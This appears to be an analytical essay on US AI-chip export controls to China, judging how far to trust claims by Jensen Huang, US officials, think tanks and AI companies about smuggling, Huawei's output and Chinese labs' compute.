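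To show how much spare capacity China has, Huang said that it has data centres "sitting completely empty but fully powered". This may instead be evidence of a chip shortage, since a country that had electricity and buildings but could not get enough good chips would have data centres like these. They could also be empty because local governments and speculators built too many, or built them in the wrong places.

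Speaking about China in the same interview, Huang said that the best AI researchers come up with very smart algorithms "because they are limited in compute". He also said that the United States has a hundred times more compute than anywhere else in the world.

These statements do not quite contradict each other. Huang told Patel that China had already passed the threshold for the dangers Patel was worried about, and by "plenty" he seems to have meant enough compute to build a model like Mythos. A lab can have that much and still be short of compute, so even in his most confident claim Huang was not really denying that Chinese labs are short of it.

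His policy advice also assumes that extra compute is useful. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. It's hard to see why that lead would matter if a country with a hundredth of the compute could do just as well.

### Wanting the best chip and needing it

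Huang regularly says in the same appearance that China can do without Nvidia and that it wants a great many of Nvidia's chips. He told Chinese state television that China would advance without Nvidia and that he very much hoped to keep serving the Chinese market. On its May 2025 earnings call, Nvidia told investors that China had the compute it needed and that the company was losing a market of nearly $50 billion.

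Demand for the best chip is compatible with having an adequate substitute, though critics treat the two as contradictory. Suppose that a Huawei chip costs $10,000 and does half the work of an H200. A buyer who could get either would pay up to $20,000 for the H200, and more after counting its lower electricity bill and the software that already works with it. Nvidia could sell billions of dollars' worth of chips to buyers like this. If Washington stopped the sales, each of them would order two Huawei chips for every H200 they had wanted, and get the same compute for somewhat more money.

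The reply works only if Huawei can supply more chips than it already does. If it already sells everything it can make, the buyers cannot get twice as many, and they will have less compute without Nvidia. In that case, they would buy every Huawei chip and every Nvidia chip on offer.

Huang's main argument for selling to China depends on whether chips are plentiful or scarce there. In his prepared statement to the House committees in December 2026, he argued that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). Nvidia can deny Huawei scale only by taking sales away from it. If chips are plentiful in China, each H200 sold there probably replaces a few of Huawei's chips, so selling hurts Huawei and adds little to Chinese compute. If chips are scarce, Huawei sells every chip it makes anyway, and each H200 gives a Chinese lab extra compute.

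A longer-term version of Huang's argument holds even if Chinese labs are short of chips. Engineers who keep working on Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and may still want them once Huawei can make enough of its own. But for the next few years, Huang's case depends on Chinese labs not being very short of chips, which he is badly placed to judge.

### What Huang said about smuggling

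Diversion adds to Chinese labs' compute, and it is one of the few subjects on which Huang made confident statements and later had to answer for them under oath.

In 2025 Jensen Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). At CSIS that December he described an Nvidia system that weighs two tons, costs $3 million and has 1.5 million parts. He said "I really would love to see it" about the claim that people were smuggling such systems, and added that a smuggler would need enough of them to fill a football field. This is a fair point about Nvidia's largest systems, but the company's chips also go into much smaller servers, which are far easier to hide.

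By late 2026 most of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Senator Chris Van Hollen. Investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, which it denies, along with any other wrongdoing. Van Hollen said that Huang had claimed in October 2026 to have studied and counted all of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Huang also had a personal reason to think well of the company, because he had had a personal relationship with one of its former executives. He told senators that his business team had managed the account throughout.

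On 1 December 2026, two House committees interviewed Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. He had "seen reports" of smuggling, in the committee's paraphrase, and did not deny that it had occurred. The committee says that members asked him many times whether he stood by his earlier denials, and that he would not answer and pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures instead. Refusing to repeat the denials is different from saying that they were false. Some coverage said he had "recanted", a word that came from Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee.

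Huang explained why diversion is hard to prevent. Other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, which then go to data centres and cloud providers, and he told the committees that there were "too many points of leakages" along the way, according to NPR. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he accepted the need to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules. He also said that selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips would be good for America. That answer can't have helped him with two hostile chairmen, so he probably believes it.

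The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page transcript, together about one a page. The chairmen have an interest too, since they used the same press release to urge Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. The total also includes answers to questions about Huang's security clearance and private life, not just chips.

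The individual questions are more useful than the total. According to the committee, Huang did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the company, or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. NPR reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025 and that Huang learned of this only afterwards.

A witness may say "I do not recall" because it is true, or because giving a false number is perjury and it is almost impossible to prove that someone is lying about having forgotten. Either way, Huang's answers make his earlier public assurances weaker evidence. If he did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, those assurances rested on what his staff had told him, or on very little. Nvidia surely has the figures, but by his own testimony its chief executive often did not have them.

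Two days later, at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang went further. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", he told Tim Scott, the committee's chairman (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his written statement, Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

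He chose his words about Megaspeed carefully. On Tuesday, his prepared statement for the House read, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". On Thursday, he told the Senate, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and mentioned recent media reports that raised further questions. The later statement describes only what he had believed, so it could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted chips. He made a similar statement about Nvidia as a whole, saying he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

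Van Hollen asked whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had transferred chips to China. According to Decoding Fox News's edited transcript, Huang replied that Nvidia had visited the sites and compared the chips there with its shipping records. He said, "we have found no evidence that the claims were substantiated". When Van Hollen asked whether that included the affiliates, Huang said that Nvidia was learning about them from media reports and did not yet know all of them. On whether Blackwell chips had reached China, he said, "I don't think we have any conclusions we can make."

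NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Huang had acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced AI chips were smuggled to China. Huang did reverse his position, but he said only that he believed smuggling was happening. He gave no quantities, named no smuggler and reached no conclusion about Nvidia's newer chips. He also didn't say how much the smuggled chips had helped Chinese labs.

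Admitting that smuggling had happened was against Nvidia's interest, but it hurt him less in December 2026 than it would have a year earlier. After so many press reports, and with an investigation under way, another flat denial would have hurt him more. The admission confirms what other evidence already suggested, but it doesn't show how much smuggling there was. Estimates of that have to come from people who have tried to measure it, such as SemiAnalysis.

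### How far to believe him

Huang is credible when he says that Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business. The company knows what it sold, and it reported the losses to investors, who could sue if the figures were false.

Huang's claim that the controls helped Huawei deserves moderate weight. Nvidia competes with Huawei for customers and would notice if it were losing them. Salesmen rarely praise a rival's chips, which makes the claim more credible, but Huang does so mostly in front of people who can change the export rules, which gives him a reason to exaggerate. His testimony is better evidence that the controls helped Huawei than of how much they helped, because he can't separate their effect from that of Beijing's subsidies and Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia.

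Huang's claim of "plenty of compute" deserves very little weight. Nvidia would gain if Washington believed it, he has no direct view of the labs, and he seems to mean something weaker than the phrase suggests. His passing remark that Chinese researchers are "limited in compute" is more informative because it doesn't help the case he was making for sales. It still deserves only modest weight, since he was praising their ingenuity at the time and has no direct view of their compute. He conceded a large gap when he described a hundredfold American lead, but that figure is less useful than it looks because he gave no source and offered it to reassure Patel that selling to China was safe.

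Whether the controls failed depends on the standard used. The Commerce Department's standard concerned China's military and surveillance. According to the House committee, Huang testified that he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology, was not aware that the Chinese military used its chips, and would defer to the US government on such matters. He therefore has no particular authority to say whether the controls worked by that standard, though he can speak with authority about what they cost Nvidia.

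## US officials, for and against selling chips to China

Jensen Huang told the House committees that he would defer to the US government on how China's military uses Nvidia's technology. But US officials disagree about selling chips to China, and not along party lines. The Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule on rented compute but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Commerce had resisted new restrictions for some time while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed for them, according to CNN's reporting in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

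Bessent had also confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. President Trump said one of the two "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up with China".

### Officials who say China needs American chips

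In January 2026 two former deputy national security advisers, Matt Pottinger from Trump's first term and Jon Finer from the Biden administration, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Pottinger called the H200 sales a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the witnesses warned of serious national security risks. Their agreement carries more weight because they served presidents of different parties, but both had worked for governments that restricted technology sales to China, so they had similar records to defend.

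John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP (2025), made a more detailed argument in a letter to Lutnick four days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Reports said the White House thought Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, was as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 of the newer Blackwell chips. Moolenaar granted that Huawei's system was faster on one measure, but wrote that it used more than five times as many chips and that progress in AI depends on a country's total compute.

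Moolenaar also cited a finding that the 910C's critical components came from Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei's next chip, which a Chinese factory was to make, was less capable. He took this as a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not yet make anything as good at scale.

Moolenaar called the controls "highly effective" and credited them to Trump, although the Biden administration wrote the main rules on AI chips. He was trying to change the mind of a president from his own party. That also gives his dissent some weight, since a Republican chairman could more easily have kept quiet. Brian Mast, another Republican chairman, was blunter with David Sacks, the White House adviser who backed the sales. "I advise the opposite", he wrote, according to ArcaMax.

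### Officials who want to sell

Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the administration in January 2025, thought China was too close behind for a ban to do much good. That June he said China was perhaps "three to six months" behind in AI, and that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", according to a Reuters story carried by techpartner.news, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. The White House later said he meant China's models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

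He defended a policy of selling China good chips but not the best. He said in a Bloomberg interview that by selling "lagging" chips "you can take market share away from Huawei", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites an unnamed person as saying that Trump approved the H200 after concluding that the security risk was low because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance.

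Like Huang's argument for sales, this argument holds only if Huawei can make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and we can infer very little about that from the quality of one system.

Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks also told Bloomberg that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" because they wanted to be independent. This undercut his side's plan to take customers from Huawei, so he had little reason to invent it. But he was relying on a news article, which he later identified as a Financial Times report that Beijing was about to limit purchases, so his remark adds almost nothing to that report. The remark is also about what the Chinese government wanted, and Chinese labs may have wanted something different. According to Legis1, Commerce had approved roughly $10 billion in licences tied to the H200 by July 2026, which suggests that plenty of Chinese companies hoped to buy it.

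### What the 200,000 figure counted

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" and that most or all of them would go to companies in China, according to the Reuters text in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He added that China was "catching up quickly". People on both sides still use the 200,000 figure.

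When Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, asked whether the 200,000 figure covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips, Kessler answered only for Huawei's Ascend line, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. His answer therefore left out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. Lutnick had already used the same number more loosely, estimating that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips of the kind that train AI "or run smartphones", according to a Bloomberg paraphrase in Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind*.

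Kessler also gave a rate of production, but a lab's compute depends on the stock of chips it can use. Huawei had a large stock of parts. Moolenaar wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. These were dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, and a 910C contains two of them. In February 2026 remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said the smuggled TSMC parts were equivalent to 1.5 million of Huawei's best chips. The two figures match at two dies per chip, so they probably come from the same estimate and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

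A stock of that size would last seven and a half years at 200,000 chips a year. Kessler did not make clear whether his figure included chips that Huawei assembled from these dies. If it did, China's own factories were making fewer than 200,000. If it didn't, Huawei could deliver far more chips than he suggested, provided it could get the memory for them. Huizenga said it was unclear from public reports whether Huawei had made any AI chips without the smuggled stock.

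The figure also left out every Nvidia chip that Chinese labs bought legally, obtained through diversion or rented abroad. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter before the April 2025 restriction, and SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which are also separate from Huawei's output.

For Huawei alone, the number does show a weak position. Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview with Huang, said a 910C was worth a third to a half of an H200. At that rate, 200,000 910Cs would equal about 67,000 to 100,000 H200s. Zafar cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers in 2024.

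| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, 2025 | about 200,000 | advanced chips China could make, possibly including phone chips |
| Kessler, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips in 2025 |
| Press reports, December 2025 | 600,000 | Huawei's planned output of 910Cs in 2026 |
| White House officials, through an unnamed source, December 2025 | "a few million" | 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026 |
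| Huizenga, February 2026 | 1.5 million | finished chips that the smuggled TSMC parts could supply |

Six months after Kessler testified, administration officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to the source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. That is at least a tenfold rise in a year from Kessler's ceiling, while the press reports implied a threefold rise. Even if Huawei had saved every smuggled TSMC die for 2026, it could have made only about 1.5 million chips from them, and Chinese factories would have had to supply the rest.

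The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips is at most about 5% of Nvidia's 2024 shipments, and Nvidia's output grew a great deal in 2025, so the Council must have assumed that Huawei made more chips than he said. It may have been generous to Huawei on purpose, since it was arguing that even large increases would leave China far behind. But if even opponents of chip sales were willing to use a higher number, Kessler's was probably on the low side.

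Both the low and the high government figures helped the people who gave them. The small number in June suggested that Kessler's bureau was doing its job, and his warning about China catching up supported the $303 million budget he was defending at the same hearing, as Axios (2025) reported. The much larger number in December made H200 sales look harmless. Kessler's figure deserves more trust because he gave it to Congress under his own name, with a definition, while the December figure of "a few million" came from one anonymous person's account of what other people had concluded. Kessler's figure also became inconvenient for his own administration within weeks, when Moolenaar quoted it in a July letter against H20 sales (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

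Kessler's testimony is fairly good evidence that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese labs were short of compute that year, because Kessler left out most of the places they could get compute.

### What officials know that outsiders don't

Some officials see evidence that nobody else does. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources inside companies. The Commerce Department learns from licence applications who wants which chips, how many, and for what. Investigators can seize shipments and demand a company's records. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the intelligence is secret, the law keeps the applications confidential, and prosecutors don't publish evidence while a case is open.

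An official with such evidence could be an excellent witness, but the public, and sometimes even members of Congress, can't easily tell that official from one who only pretends to have it. Moolenaar ended his letter by asking for a briefing on the evidence behind the H200 decision. His Democratic colleagues on the committee had already written in July 2025 that they no longer had confidence that the administration was following a "rigorous, evidence-based" process (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

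Officials also know less than their positions suggest. Huizenga said the government learned of Huawei's TSMC smuggling only because a technology blog discovered it and told the Bureau of Industry and Security. Moolenaar's footnotes cite Bloomberg, Reuters, SemiAnalysis and the research group Epoch AI, so his letter adds little independent evidence. Former officials are even weaker witnesses on recent events. Finer (2026), who had left office a year earlier, said in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that he was testifying in a personal capacity.

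Public enforcement statistics are a poor measure of chip smuggling. In June 2025 Lutnick told senators that the bureau and the Justice Department had secured 22 criminal convictions and seized goods worth $185.5 million, plus another $40 million, according to Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Those totals cover export enforcement in general. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the three settlements he named involved chipmaking equipment, design software, and micro-electronics and car software. He also mentioned a more relevant case, an indictment over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. More agents will also find more smuggling even if the amount being smuggled stays the same.

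### What officials stand to gain

Kessler asked Congress in July 2026 to raise his enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. He said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, which may well be true but is also what an agency head would say to get more money. Lutnick told a congressional committee that export agents bring in "way, way more revenue" through fines, Roll Call (2026) reported. Officials who want bigger budgets have reason to stress that smuggling is a serious threat and to avoid suggesting that it grew because they did a bad job.

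The government also gets a share of the sales. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The surcharge on the $2.4 billion in licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in the October 2026 quarter would be $600 million, more than the $450 million Kessler's whole bureau requested for a year. That is still a tiny amount for the federal government, so the share probably matters more as something the president can point to when critics say he did China a favour.

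Trade talks look like a stronger motive. Trump defended the delay in declaring Megaspeed a security threat by saying acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up" with Beijing. Legis1 described an eight-month freeze on additions to the Entity List, which names companies that need special permission to receive American technology. The freeze overlapped with a trade truce. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. Commerce put the company on the list only on 23 November 2026, after the scandal had broken.

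Official inaction is therefore very weak evidence that nothing was wrong. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was still saying Washington would tighten the controls "if" it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Hassett may have meant only the newest chips, but Kessler had told Congress about the diversion indictment four months earlier.

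Officials also have their own decisions to defend. Quartz (2026) covered guidance on whether Chinese companies could buy restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The bureau's spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Reuters reported that the opening emerged after the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule. If the requirements had applied all along, that decision did not create a loophole.

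### Raimondo's "fool's errand"

Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department when it wrote the 2022 and 2023 export controls. In December 2024, a month before leaving office, she told the Wall Street Journal, "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'* (Ward and Fitch, 2024) also paraphrased her as saying that restrictions had not held back China's progress. This looks like a statement against interest, since she was belittling her own department's work.

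The rest of the interview makes it less of one. Raimondo was comparing export controls with the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion law that supports American chipmaking. Ward and Fitch reported that she said the law "matters more than export controls". Her department ran that programme too, so she was promoting one of her policies over another. She was also about to leave office and had little to lose.

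Raimondo also said that the controls remained important but were little more than "speed bumps" for China. Her department had issued new controls three weeks earlier, which Moolenaar attacked for their loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, 2024). A year before the interview, she had said "We cannot let China get these chips" while asking for more enforcement money (Martin, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, 2023). One can believe both that the US should deny China its best chips and that doing so won't stop Chinese progress.

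She admitted, against her own interest, that the controls slow China down without stopping it. That admission deserves moderate weight, especially against officials who promise more. But she was talking about China's technological progress in general, and mostly about the race to make chips, so her remark is almost no evidence about how much compute Chinese labs have.

### What DeepSeek's smuggled chips would prove

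Two politicians have cited news reports that DeepSeek trains its models on smuggled Nvidia chips, but neither offered evidence of their own. In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips", citing a Bloomberg article about a report by The Information. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee opening highlights alleged AI chip smuggling to China*, a committee member at a later House hearing cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells.

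If the reports are true, they support stricter enforcement. Smuggled chips carry legal risks and usually cost extra, so the reports also suggest that DeepSeek could not get what it wanted legally. "Forced" may be too strong, though, since a lab might pay more for Nvidia chips just to avoid rewriting its software.

The same reports weaken the claim that the controls limit Chinese labs' compute. Smuggled chips reduce DeepSeek's shortage by an amount that depends on how many it runs, and Moolenaar gave no number.

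The smuggling reports also damage the case for selling. Sacks argued that DeepSeek's success showed China could advance despite the controls, according to The Japan Times. If DeepSeek relied on smuggled American chips, its success is poor evidence that Chinese labs can do without them. Officials who favour restriction therefore have a motive to believe the reports, since otherwise they have to explain how a lab under their controls built such a good model.

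Rhodium, a research firm, has estimated the combined effect of the leaks and licensed sales. It expects the US to have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. That would rise to twelve times if the US strictly enforced controls against smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200s. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would lose about half of their compute. On these numbers, they are well behind even with the leaks. Proof that DeepSeek used smuggled chips would therefore suggest that its shortage was smaller than the rules imply, but not that it had enough compute.

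## Analysts and American AI companies that favour strict controls

Analysts who want strict controls work mostly from published figures, while US officials often ask the public to trust evidence it cannot see. The best of these analysts show their calculations, so readers can check much of their work. American AI companies make a similar case with more inside knowledge, but they also have a bigger stake because they compete with Chinese labs and gain if those labs stay short of chips.

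### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

In December 2025, soon after Trump agreed to H200 sales, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations set out to show that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in China. He multiplied the number of AI chips each company makes by the speed of each chip and compared the totals.

He measured speed by total processing performance, which the export rules also use. By that measure, the best American chips were about five times as fast as Huawei's best, the 910C, and the two companies' published plans implied a seventeenfold gap by late 2027. He based his estimate of quantity on Huang's statement that Nvidia would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, and assumed 50% growth in each of the next two years. He deliberately guessed high for Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, which is four times Kessler's ceiling, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

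A reader can roughly check McGuire's 5% figure for 2025 by converting both companies' output into 910Cs. Huawei made 0.8 million. Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, of which about a fifth were Hoppers, each worth about 1.25 910Cs on paper, and the rest were Blackwells, each worth perhaps four or five. Nvidia's total is then between 15 and 19 million, and Huawei's output is 4 to 5% of that. McGuire also halved his guesses for Huawei, which brought them down to the high end of public estimates, and got under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027.

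The conclusion holds even if the inputs contain large errors. If Huawei had made twice as many chips as McGuire's high guess, it would still have produced only about a tenth as much compute as Nvidia.

McGuire lists several things he left out and says that including them would probably make the American lead look larger. Cambricon's chips would add about 12% to Huawei's total, for example, while Google's would add 34% to Nvidia's. But his calculation, like Kessler's estimate, omits older, smuggled and rented chips, and including those would make the lead look smaller.

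McGuire also has to show that low output means a shortage. He points out that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. This shows that Chinese labs would probably like more chips, but not that they could pay for them. He thinks Chinese cloud companies invest a seventh as much as American ones mainly because they can't get chips. The analyst Kyle Chan, testifying to the Select Committee in April 2026, blamed both the controls and a lack of capital. He noted that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

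### What free sales of the H200 would have added

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates how far unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American lead. By its calculation, a cluster of H200s does about 70% as much training work per dollar as one built from the best Blackwells, so a Chinese lab could match an American cluster by spending roughly 50% more. The institute assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as it had earlier assumed they would spend on Blackwells, except that state subsidies would be smaller. It argued that almost every imported chip would add to China's total because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand.

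The resulting ratios vary widely, partly because Chinese demand is uncertain and partly because they depend on whether American labs can use 4-bit arithmetic, a less precise way of calculating that Blackwells do very fast and Hoppers can't do at all. Other estimates count different things.

| Estimate | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, for 2026 | 25 to 1 | Nvidia's output and Huawei's |
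| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 | New compute in each country, with no exports or smuggling |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1.3 to 1 up to 6.7 to 1 | New compute in each country, with unlimited H200 sales |
| Rhodium, for 2027 | 6 to 1 | Compute that each country's firms can use, with leaks and licensed sales |

A campaigner could accurately quote either 49 or 6 from this table. The first two rows describe what China could make itself, and only Rhodium tried to estimate what Chinese firms could use under something like the actual rules.

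When analysts publish their calculations, readers can more easily catch this kind of selection, as well as plain mistakes. The Institute for Progress gives the smallest lead under unlimited sales as 1.2 in its summary and 1.3 in the body. McGuire says that the 910C does 60% of the work of Nvidia's H100, but elsewhere that the H100 is 60% better. The first figure would make the H100 67% better. Neither mistake changes a conclusion. Huang gave no calculation for his claim of "plenty of compute", so readers can't check it for similar mistakes.

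### How much rests on one research firm

Readers still have to take some of the inputs on trust, and many come from SemiAnalysis, which sells research and consulting on the chip industry. McGuire cites the firm's estimate that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough fast memory. The Institute for Progress uses the firm's forecast of Huawei's die supply. SemiAnalysis was also the source for the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which supporters of controls repeated widely in early 2025, so their agreement on these points mostly reflects one firm's opinion.

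SemiAnalysis has a reason to be accurate that a think tank lacks, because clients who lose money on a bad estimate can cancel their subscriptions. It also has a reason to publish striking numbers, which attract new clients, and it often relies on anonymous sources.

The minutes of Liang's investor meeting allow a rough check on SemiAnalysis's figure for DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, so the collection was worth about 25,000 full-strength Hoppers. The minutes give about 20,000, most of them newly arrived, which would leave DeepSeek with fewer than 10,000 before the latest deliveries. SemiAnalysis may have counted chips that belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. Otherwise, either its estimate was too high or the figure in the minutes is too low.

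### The case from DeepSeek's American rivals

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model's success made the controls more important. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, came out about a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it to be as good as a model trained with half their compute. By these estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models (¼ × ½), so DeepSeek had at best kept up with the trend.

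Amodei added that labs spend these savings on bigger models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. He thought smugglers might get tens of thousands into China but not millions, so well-enforced controls could decide whether China had such AI.

Amodei is well placed to know how much extra compute improves a model, because his company trains them. American companies' spending plans reflect the same belief that more compute makes models better. Chan put the planned spending of the four largest at $650 billion for 2026. Amodei knew much less about DeepSeek's chips. He relied on the reported figure of 50,000 but warned that nobody could be certain of it.

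He also wrote that DeepSeek's researchers were "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies". He needed this point because if DeepSeek had matched American models with very few chips, readers might have concluded that chips don't matter much.

Gregory Allen soon defended the controls with nearly the opposite account in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He quoted Liang's 2024 remark that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money, and took it as a sign that the controls worked. Both accounts can be true only if DeepSeek had enough compute for R1 but wanted far more for later models.

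Allen attributed DeepSeek's success to a delay in tightening export controls. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, which stayed legal to sell to China until the 2023 rule. Former officials told him the government knew by December 2022 that its limits were too loose. Readers can look up DeepSeek's figures but have to trust the unnamed officials' account.

By May 2026 Anthropic was describing Chinese labs as badly short of compute. Its *2028* (2026) says that they have world-class talent and that a lack of compute holds them back. It says they keep close to American labs by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Circumstances had changed since Amodei's essay, so the company did not necessarily contradict itself. But both times it treated good Chinese models as a reason for tighter controls, and McGuire treats Huawei's weakness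 as evidence that the controls work. Since supporters of strict controls cite both Chinese success and Chinese weakness in their favour, they need to say what evidence would count against their argument.

Anthropic says that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Washington does both and Chinese labs are still only a few months behind in 2028, Anthropic will have been wrong about how much compute matters. The company also concedes that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. That concession deserves more weight than the rest of its testimony because it weakens Anthropic's own case that the controls explain the gap.

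The controls help American labs by limiting their rivals' chips, and may also leave more chips for the labs themselves. Allen argues that while Nvidia can't meet demand, every chip it sells to China is one fewer for its other customers, who are mostly American. However, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China. Giving up those customers suggests that its leaders believe what they say about Beijing, but it isn't evidence of how many chips Chinese labs have.

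OpenAI has much the same interest as Anthropic but has not made the same argument. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that the controls would work. "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing", he said, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China’s AI surge*. He also thought that China could probably build inference capacity faster, Windows Central reported. In February 2026 he called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*.

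Altman would gain from a shortage in China, so his doubts carry more weight than Huang's. But he also has an interest in voicing them, because warnings about China help an American company that wants government support. In May 2026 Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told congressional leaders that compute was "the most critical resource" for a nation and urged them to secure more of it for the US government. He didn't mention export controls or a Chinese shortage.

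OpenAI mainly accuses DeepSeek of copying. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told the Select Committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American labs, and that OpenAI had detected new methods of getting round its defences. OpenAI is in a position to know because it can see who uses its models, but outsiders can't examine its records.

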